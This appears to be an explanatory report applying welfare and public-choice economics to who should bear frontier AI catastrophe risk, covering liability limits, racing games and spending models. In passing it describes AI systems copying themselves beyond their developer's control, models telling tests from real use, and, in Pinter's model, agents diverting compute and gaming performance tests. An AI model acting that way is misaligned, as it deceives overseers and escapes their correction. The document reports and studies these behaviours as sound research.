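# Market failure and government failure: who should hold frontier AI risk?

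## What are the two lenses, and what does it mean to hold frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text, produce software or operate a computer, while a specialised one does a single job. Few organisations can build a frontier system. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. So a small number of firms decide how the most powerful systems work and when other people can use them.

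The two lenses are bodies of economic theory about how decisions about risk go wrong, and each can be used to predict how an actor will behave. Welfare economists study when private firms will take too much risk with other people's lives and property. Public choice theorists study why the governments that might step in may do no better.

The risk at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm so large that no firm could pay for it, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse, for example if a person with no laboratory training used a model to help make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

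Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. An example would be a system that copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and kept acting there. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that systems did not yet have the abilities for this. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

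In both cases most of the victims would not be customers. A person could die in an epidemic without ever having paid for a chatbot. Welfare economics studies such harms to people outside a transaction.

### Market failure

Most early writers on economics assumed that the state had to correct self-interest. Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, credit Adam Smith with arguing the opposite, that under certain conditions people who pursue their own gain through trade also promote the general welfare. Later economists tried to specify those conditions, which required a standard of success.

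The usual standard is Pareto efficiency. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. This test is easy to pass. Even a country in which one man owns nearly everything can pass it, since any transfer to the poor would make him worse off. Because the test is easy, it matters when a market fails it. Failure means that somebody could gain without anyone else losing.

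Suppose a factory saves $1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, and the fishermen downstream lose $3 million. If the fishermen paid the factory $2 million to stop, each side would be $1 million better off. The dumping is therefore inefficient as well as unfair. The fishermen's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. This is a market failure, which means that private decisions leave some people worse off than they need to be, with no offsetting gain to others.

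The RAND economist Charles Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of “Non-Market Failure”*, gives two reasons why bargains like the fishermen's fail to happen. It may cost too much to establish who has a right to what, or to exclude people who have not paid. And nobody knows what the deal is worth to each person, partly because each hopes that the others will pay for it (the "free rider" problem). Two dozen fishermen might still reach a deal, but the several billion people exposed to an AI catastrophe, plus those not yet born, could not.

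Wolf also gives the condition for efficiency exactly. The right amount of a good is the amount at which

mc = v + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

where mc is the cost of producing one more unit, v is what that unit is worth to its buyer, and each e is what it is worth to one of k other people. Buyer and seller look only at v. If the e's are positive, as with education, the market supplies too little. If they are negative, as with aircraft noise, it supplies too much.

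A pure public good is the limiting case, in which v is zero and all the value lies in the e's. Bourne (2019), writing for a free-market think tank, gives the textbook definition of a public good as non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can be kept from benefiting once it exists. His example is missile defence. Preventing an AI-assisted epidemic has the same two features.

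Bourne complains that people stretch the term "public good" to cover anything a government provides, and the warning applies to AI safety too. Training a model to invent fewer citations makes it safer in a sense, but the paying customer gets most of the benefit, so a firm can charge for it. Preventing catastrophes is much closer to a pure public good, though not quite one, because the firm's own owners and staff would suffer too.

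The history of the idea explains an ambiguity in it. The English economist Arthur Pigou laid the groundwork in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), which gave rise to the notion of social cost, the cost to the decision-maker plus the cost to everyone else. Marciano and Medema point out that Pigou gave only a small part of his attention to externalities, and that economists before the Second World War mostly worried about the failure of the market system as a whole, with unemployment and monopoly in mind.

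The narrower modern meaning comes from Francis Bator, an economist at MIT. In *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (1958), he defined market failure as the failure of an idealised price system to sustain desirable activities or to stop undesirable ones. He judged desirability by comparison with the outcome that would maximise welfare. He grouped the causes into three types: resources that nobody can charge for, production that gets cheaper with scale and so tends towards monopoly, and public goods.

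Bator thus measures markets against the solution to a mathematical problem. A market can fail by this standard even when no government or other existing institution would come closer to meeting it, so a finding of market failure doesn't establish who could correct it.

### Government failure

Public choice is the economic study of politics. Its practitioners assume that voters, politicians and officials respond to their own incentives, much as buyers and sellers do. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who laid much of the field's foundation in 1962, saw no reason to suppose that people's character changes when they move from business into public life.

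They thought it useful to assume that everybody is selfish, so long as the assumption explained some part of political behaviour, but they did not claim that it was true. They also thought government had a purpose. In their example, Robinson Crusoe is better at fishing and Friday is better at climbing palms, so the two men trade. But one fortress will protect them both, so they build it together. The fortress is a public good, and the two men get it through politics.

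A government failure occurs when a state's action or inaction does worse than an available alternative. Inaction counts because when a state could reduce a danger and doesn't, it has also determined how much of that danger people will face.

When Wolf wrote, economists had a fairly complete list of the ways markets fail but nothing comparable for governments, so he set out to supply one. He starts with how each is funded. A firm is paid by its customers, so if it makes things nobody wants, it eventually closes. A public agency is funded by taxes. Its output, such as national security or regulation, is hard to measure, and it is usually the only producer, so no reliable mechanism shuts down a programme that does not work.

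An agency has no customers to guide its decisions about whom to promote and which office gets the larger budget, so it makes up its own standards, which Wolf calls "internalities". Staff pursue these private organisational goals alongside the public purpose or in place of it.

One of Wolf's examples is an instruction that a Chief of Naval Operations sent to his commanders in 1972, after spending targets for the year had risen by more than $400 million. The admiral warned that any spending shortfall could mean a lower ceiling the next year, and he pressed for top management attention. Wolf interprets this as telling the commanders to find ways to spend money quickly and that they would be judged by whether they did. The navy treated the size of its budget as a measure of its performance, which can happen without anyone being corrupt or lazy. An AI safety agency could similarly judge itself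 by the number of models it had tested, whether or not the tests made anyone safer.

Internalities are the opposite of externalities, in that an agency pursues goals it ought to leave out, whereas a firm ignores costs it ought to count. Wolf lists three further types of failure: needlessly high and rising costs, "derived externalities" (unforeseen side effects of a policy), and an unfair distribution of the results.

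### Why one failure does not prove the other side right

The market failure and government failure lenses are theories about different actors, so both can be true at once, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Firms may spend too little on preventing catastrophes, and the officials who would replace or supervise them may also have bad incentives.

Wolf quotes the Victorian philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that the shortcomings of laissez-faire do not by themselves justify government interference, because the drawbacks of interfering may be worse in a particular case. In Wolf's terms, the inadequacy of markets is a necessary but not sufficient condition for public intervention.

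Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm left to itself runs a 3 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year, and that a decision-maker who counted the effects on everyone would accept 1 in 1,000. The gap between the two is the market failure. A regulator with good engineers might reduce the risk to 2 in 1,000. One that mainly counts completed forms might pull the firm's safety staff off their work and raise the risk to 4 in 1,000. The market failure is the same size in both cases, so nobody can predict from its size which kind of regulator they will get.

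Equally, the fact that a regulator is clumsy does not mean that firms would be careful without one. Economists call it the nirvana fallacy to condemn either institution for falling short of an ideal when the real alternative is also flawed. Wolf thought it crucial to ask which failure is greater, but he concluded that the answer is indeterminate in general, so one has to look at each case.

### The six jobs in holding a risk

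To hold a risk is to have the power to decide how much of it to take. For frontier AI, no single decision determines how much risk to take, so this power divides into at least six jobs.

The first is building the systems, which includes choosing what to train and how much staff and computing power to devote to safety. Some of the risk arises here, since a firm could lose control of a system it had never sold. The next is release, which means deciding who gets access and behind what safeguards. This decision can be final. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer has published them.

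Someone must also set standards for how safe a system must be and what counts as proof. Inspecting systems to find out whether they meet those standards is a separate job. Another is paying for harm after it happens. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand. The last job is ordering a stop to training or to the use of a system already on sale.

One body could do all six jobs, as when a state builds and inspects its own weapons, or several bodies could share them. A legislature might set the standard, a private auditor inspect, a court decide who pays and a ministry order the stop. The division matters for the two lenses because an institution may be good at one job and bad at another. For example, the engineers who built a system probably know most about its faults, but their employer also loses most from a delay.

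As of December 2026 most of these jobs sit with the firms, at least in the United States. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the systems and ordinarily decide when to release them. They also write most of the standards. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that risk management was still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. Inspection is beginning to move outside the firms, though not far. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards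 in place by 31 January 2027. A firm pays for harm only to the extent that a court finds it liable and it has the money. Victims bear the rest of the loss unless a government helps them. A firm can stop its own systems, and the US government has shown that it can force a stop as well.

It did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* includes Anthropic's account, which was that the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software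 vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The order restricted access by nationality, although any such method would work equally well for Americans.

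## Why would a firm spend too little on preventing a catastrophe?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to a government order. Most releases involve no such order. The firm weighs what it might gain against what it might lose, and in a catastrophe it would lose far less than everyone else combined.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion by releasing a new model. The release carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion of harm, nearly all of it to people who have no dealings with the firm. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $50 billion. If only the firm benefits from the release, society loses $30 billion on average.

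A catastrophe would bankrupt the firm, but its owners would lose only the $1 trillion the firm was worth. Victims would go uncompensated for the other $49 trillion of harm. The firm's own expected loss is therefore 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is less than the $20 billion it stands to gain, so it goes ahead.

Making the firm legally responsible for all the harm doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes full liability. Liability alone would deter the firm only if it had at least $20 trillion to lose, since 0.1% of $20 trillion is the $20 billion it hopes to gain.

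Suppose the firm could halve the chance of catastrophe by spending $10 billion on extra testing and security. Expected harm would fall by $25 billion, so society would gain $15 billion after the cost of the measure. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by only $0.5 billion, leaving it $9.5 billion worse off. The firm would pay at most $1 billion to remove the risk completely, while society would gain from paying anything up to $50 billion.

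Suppose users also get $40 billion of value from the model beyond what they pay. Together with the firm's $20 billion, the benefits come to $60 billion against $50 billion of expected harm, so releasing the model leaves society $10 billion better off. A ban would prevent that gain. So would full liability, if the firm somehow had $50 trillion to pay with, because the firm would bear all of the expected harm but collect only $20 billion of the benefits, and would not release the model. In Wolf's terms, the model has positive e's as well as negative ones, and the firm ignores both.

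The extra testing would still be worth buying because it would raise society's net gain from $10 billion to $25 billion, but the firm would still skip it. A firm can therefore spend too little on safety even when it is right to release the model.

These sums let users' gains offset strangers' losses, which is a looser test than Pareto efficiency. Anyone who thinks no amount of convenience makes up for a stranger's death will reject the second version of the example.

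### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Someone who owns too little to pay the damages they may owe is judgment-proof. In the simplest example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000.

Society does best at the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)L

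where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises) and L is the harm. At that point the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But suppose the injurer has assets y, which are smaller than L, and cares only about its average gain or loss. It will minimise

x + p(x)y

instead. In the invented example, y is a fiftieth of L. A dollar of care would have to prevent $50 of expected harm before the firm got its dollar back.

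A firm that could cause more harm than its assets can cover takes too little care, and it also takes up activities it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant even though an accident could cost billions. The utility may then spend too little on running the plant safely.

Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident as well as the size of the firm. If a faulty model did $5 billion of damage, a trillion-dollar firm could pay in full, so the prospect of a lawsuit would give it a good reason to be careful. A firm this rich is judgment-proof only against disasters that do more damage than the firm is worth.

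The choice of liability rule may affect how much a firm spends on prevention. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence works better on injurers with limited assets, because they can escape liability entirely by taking the required care. His model assumes that care takes effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* assumes that care costs money, and finds that strict liability works better. AI firms mostly pay for safety with money, in salaries and computing time, so the second result probably fits them better.

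Neither rule gives a firm much incentive to prevent a harm 50 times its assets. Suppose a court would treat the $10 billion of extra testing as the required level of care. A firm that skipped it would face an expected penalty of $1 billion, so negligence would be cheaper.

We also can't rely on such a firm to insure itself. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would go towards losses he would otherwise never have had to pay. Shavell found that a risk-neutral injurer buys no cover at all. A government can make insurance compulsory, but the effect on care depends on whether insurers can observe how much care the firm takes (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

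All of this assumes that the victims win in court. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the companies that build applications on its model, and the users. If the firm in the example had only an even chance of losing the case, its expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

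The prospect of a government bailout would further weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Trout (2025) calls this distortion "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for giving insurers a larger role, but the point about bailouts doesn't depend on either.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose authors all worked at OpenAI, adds that future generations cannot penalise a firm for what it does to them. It also notes that liability works only if the legal system can still enforce a judgment after the accident. The expected penalty for causing human extinction is therefore zero, however rich the firm is.

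### Why the victims can't pay the firm to stop

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can sometimes settle such conflicts without regulation. If the law is clear about who has which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. The fishermen who paid a factory to stop dumping waste made this kind of bargain.

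Such a deal is also possible on paper in the invented example. In the version without benefits to users, if the $50 billion of expected harm is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each stands to lose $6.25. If everyone paid the firm $3 to cancel the release, it would receive $24 billion, $5 billion more than it expects to make by going ahead, and each person who paid would be $3.25 better off.

But collecting $3 from each of 8 billion people could easily cost more than $3 a head, and the free-rider problem would be at its worst with so many people. A second firm with a similar model could then ask for another $24 billion, and a third might start building one to be paid to stop.

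If the law instead gave the public the right to refuse the risk, the firm would have to buy consent from all 8 billion people, and any one of them could hold out by refusing or demanding a fortune. This would block the release even in the version where users gain $40 billion and the model makes society better off.

The two sides would also have to agree on what the risk is. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, and keep much of this to themselves. The public would be negotiating over a probability that only the firm could estimate, and the firm would have a reason to misstate it. It would exaggerate the danger if the public were paying it to hold back, and play the danger down if it were paying the public for consent.

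Coase didn't think real bargaining was free. His argument helps here mainly by showing what would have to be true for the market to solve the problem on its own.

### How much prevention would be worth buying?

The invented example shows that a firm will spend too little, but not how much would be enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to estimate that amount for the United States.

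Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that people have accepted large costs to avoid a risk of this size, but doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worth having. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But that is the value of removing the risk completely, which no one knows how to do. So Jones builds a model in which spending reduces the risk by some amount.

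In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction some years ahead. The best division is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as another dollar spent on improving the odds of survival. Rearranging that condition gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption.

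Jones first puts deliberately low numbers into this formula. He supposes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level, so η is 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% over two decades. V is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP, or about $1,500 per person, each year.

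Jones then replaces his guess about η with an explicit model of how well spending works. In his baseline case, there is a 1% risk after ten years. Half of this risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is far more than 1.8% because spending is much more effective in this model than Jones first assumed, with η at 0.275 instead of 0.01 at the best level of spending.

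Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. These figures leave out the value of future generations. If Jones also counts as many future people as are alive today, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

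In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Even in the baseline case, any spending would be a waste if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The invented firm also faced a 0.1% risk, and there the $10 billion was well spent only because it reduced the risk so much. Jones's results depend heavily on how much safety a dollar buys, which he has to guess. They show that spending several per cent of GDP could be sensible on ordinary assumptions about the value of life, but they are much weaker as an estimate of the right amount.

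Jones thinks it very likely that too little is being spent, but he gives no figure for current spending, so he doesn't measure the shortfall. A reliable total would require firms to report their safety spending separately and agree on what it includes. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, is partly catastrophe prevention and partly ordinary product development.

Still, 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, enough to develop several hundred frontier systems at hundreds of millions of dollars each. The firms' safety budgets are very unlikely to come anywhere near that amount.

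### What firms will pay to prevent

A firm does have commercial reasons to prevent some harms. As Askell and colleagues explain, customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy from somebody else. But few customers can judge the safety of a complex AI system before they use it. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

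*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the harms for which these incentives should work best. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier and the agencies can each pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

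Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so part of its gain is profit they lose.

However, the supplier may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only as much of that benefit as it can negotiate in fees. The agencies would then be willing as a group to pay for a safer model, but they negotiate separately, so they never make the payment.

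In Tsoy's model, every business harmed by an accident is a paying customer of the supplier, and the supplier may still do too little to prevent accidents. Tsoy expressly leaves out catastrophes. Including them would make the shortfall worse, because most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

Owners also have a reason to stop AI systems from wasting resources. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks how well this incentive keeps AI agents under control. Firms in his model give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to a task the owner never authorised. For example, a coding agent might work on passing a performance test instead of writing software that works. As agents divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output becomes more likely.

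Price changes partly discourage agents from diverting computing. If agents everywhere do so, firms have less useful AI to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. This gives the agents an incentive to do more useful work, but only because Pinter assumes they give some weight to their firm's profit.

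The restraint weakens as the shared risk grows. A disaster would destroy profits, but an agent that has gamed a test keeps its score. When a disaster looks more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent relative to cheating, so it diverts more capacity to cheating, which makes a disaster even more likely. In one numerical example, the same economy can end up with about 3% or about 87% of its AI capacity diverted, depending on what the agents expect each other to do.

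Each owner in Pinter's model also treats the risk of a common disaster as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install. In the single-industry version, this can lead to too much investment, and people would be better off if all firms cut back a little together. With two industries, the market can also invest too little in one of them, so the model doesn't support a general rule that firms should build less.

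He also lets owners pay to check on their agents. If every firm spends more on checking without changing anything else, people may be no better off, because wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents again have more reason to divert. But if all firms shift a little money from additional capacity to checking, the risk can fall without reducing useful output.

Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values to see which case was realistic. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little added danger from the shared risk. This is weak evidence because the models were estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves.

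### Wouldn't the owners die too?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the firm's owners and executives too, which might make them more careful. Askell and colleagues accept that a harm is not strictly an externality if the firm also suffers it, but they add that firms may still give it too little weight.

A founder's concern for her own life is unlikely to outweigh her financial gain from taking the risk. Suppose that the 0.1% chance in the invented example is a chance of human extinction, and that the founder owns 2% of the firm. Her share of the $20 billion gain is $400 million. If she values her own life at the usual $10 million, a 0.1% chance of losing it costs her $10,000. She would have to value it at more than $400 billion, 40,000 times the usual figure, before selfish caution outweighed the gain. Even the very rich, who may well value their lives more than other people do,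 would hardly value them that highly.

Counting the rest of the leadership and staff makes little difference. If the firm valued the lives of 10,000 owners and employees at $10 million each, the expected loss would be $100 million, compared with $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States.

Self-preservation is a stronger deterrent when the danger is greater or the person has less to gain. At a 10% chance of extinction, the founder would refuse if she valued her life at more than $4 billion, which is at least conceivable. An engineer whose shares would gain only $5,000 in value has a selfish reason to object even at a 0.1% chance, but engineers with small holdings don't usually decide whether to release a model.

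Jones can justify such large sums from purely selfish motives because in his model everyone pays at once, and the risk depends on the total. A single American who spent $1,500 on AI safety would barely affect her own chance of survival. The founder's decision does change the risk, but if she expects another firm to release an equally dangerous model next month, holding back would cost her $400 million and barely reduce her own risk of dying.

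## Why does racing between firms raise the risk?

Firms are in a race when each gains by moving faster than its rival. If being first is worth much more than being second, a founder who expects a rival's release next month has a reason to speed up. The firm in the earlier hypothetical example took too much risk even without a competitor, and a race would give it another reason to do so.

### A game for two firms

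Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be cautious or hurry. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and there is a 5% chance of disaster. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 15%. If both hurry, their chances of winning are even again, but the chance of disaster is 30%. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm a further amount D, whichever firm caused it.

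A firm that hurries alone wins 80% of the time in the 85% of cases without a disaster. That makes 68% of all cases, so its share of the prize is worth 68 on average, and it loses 0.15D on average to disaster. The same sums for the other cases give each firm's expected payoff:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 47.5 − 0.05D | 17 − 0.15D |
| Firm hurries | 68 − 0.15D | 35 − 0.3D |

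When D is 100, hurrying raises a firm's payoff from 42.5 to 53 if its rival is cautious, and from 2 to 5 if its rival hurries. So each firm hurries whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 42.5 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Hurrying multiplies the risk by six, though the two firms are competing for a prize that one of them would have won anyway. The game leaves out one benefit of speed, that customers get the product sooner. It also leaves out the kinds of safety that customers pay for, which Trout expects fierce competition to encourage.

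The result changes as D, a firm's loss in a disaster, grows. If its rival is cautious, hurrying adds 20.5 to a firm's expected winnings and 0.1D to its expected losses, so the firm gains by hurrying as long as D is below 205. If its rival is hurrying, the additions are 18 and 0.15D, so the firm gains only if D is below 120.

When D is between 120 and 205, each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival. This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. With D at 150, a firm that hurries alone gets 45.5 and its cautious rival gets −5.5, but the rival would do worse by hurrying too, since it would then get −10. Each firm therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down. When D is above 205, caution is better whatever the rival does.

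It would be hard to raise D to 205 by making firms liable, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth. If the prize would double a firm's value, D is about 100. For D to reach 205, the firm would already have to be worth more than twice the prize.

### How far will a team cut its precautions?

Real firms can vary in how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

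A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra danger costs it ε, which comes to ε/n on average. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

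s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is larger than en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five run a 60% risk.

The formula also shows that the risk depends on the technology. When μ is high, skill determines who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. When μ is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to get ahead, and every team drops its precautions entirely.

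Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, and μ and e still at 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, or if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader is careless only if the runner-up is close behind.

More teams usually mean more danger in this model, but a larger field is safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams keep their progress private. Each team then knows only its own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. When μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the formula for this case gives a risk of 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

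Later research complicates the finding about information as well. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites one model in which a firm that overestimates its rival takes more risk than it would if it knew the truth. In another model it cites, a firm that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk.

### What happens when more firms join?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but it delays AGI and makes the firm less likely to be first.

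One paper finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows one way this can happen. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. If a firm wins, the chance of doom equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on speed. The prize is worth 100, and each firm loses 100 if doom occurs. When each firm chooses its best split given what the others do, it spends 20% of its budget on speed in a race between two firms, 25% with three firms and 31% with ten. The risk of doom therefore also rises from 20% to 25% to 31%, even though the industry's total budget stays the same.

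A firm's own spending is part of the total it competes against. With one rival, spending 1% more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% of its previous level. With nine rivals, the same increase raises it by about 0.9%. The extra danger if the firm wins is the same in both cases, so firms with more rivals spend more on speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the risk is so high that AGI's expected value for the firms that might build it turns from positive to negative. The firms race even above that size. Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

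Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race has a 60% chance of ending in doom, and that the prize and the cost of doom are both 100. Even a firm sure to win would expect 40 − 60 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −60. If it joins, has a one-in-five chance of winning and leaves the risk unchanged, it expects 8 − 60 = −52. Joining would be worse than staying out only if it raised the chance of doom above about 67%.

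This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) likewise concludes that a race for AGI will stop only if the racers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they also lower the chance that AGI brings doom, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, but in a market above that size they raise it. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small market, even while delaying it, because each firm would have less to spend on safety. Few firms can build frontier systems, but whether the industry is below the critical size also depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much safety spending reduces that danger.

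Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Mergers would make the race less intense, but they wouldn't make firms account for the harm to outsiders.

Another option is a public project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can help in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. It might win in place of a reckless firm, and it can encourage private firms to be more careful. Suppose the risk of doom is 30% if a private firm wins and 5% if the public project wins. If the project has a one-in-five chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 25%, even if no private firm changes its behaviour. A project too slow ever to win would lack this direct benefit, and one under political pressure to win would race as the private firms do.

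### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A racing firm has two reasons to go too fast. It bears only part of the danger it creates, and it can win a prize that would otherwise go to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each reason adds to the excess speed.

In Gan's model, N labs each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The answer for a racing lab is

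V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the amount by which a month of delay reduces the total hazard. The monthly discount rate r reflects the labs' preference for earlier profits. The middle term is there because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard its speed adds. In the last term, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

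With three labs, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month, so a racing lab needs a total of about 8.3% before it will wait another month. Labs bound by a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would need only 0.25%, because delaying together doesn't change who wins.

Three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the labs still choose separately but speed no longer helps them win, they take 55 months and the chance is 12%.

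Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, which largely guarantees that the prize dominates the formula.

The prize's share of the added risk is less clear. If Gan removes the contest first, about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates for the industry, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Both causes matter, but the model doesn't reliably show which matters more.

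Even so, it suggests that liability would not be enough. If every lab took into account the full hazard its own research posed to the industry but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%, more than five times its level under the common rule.

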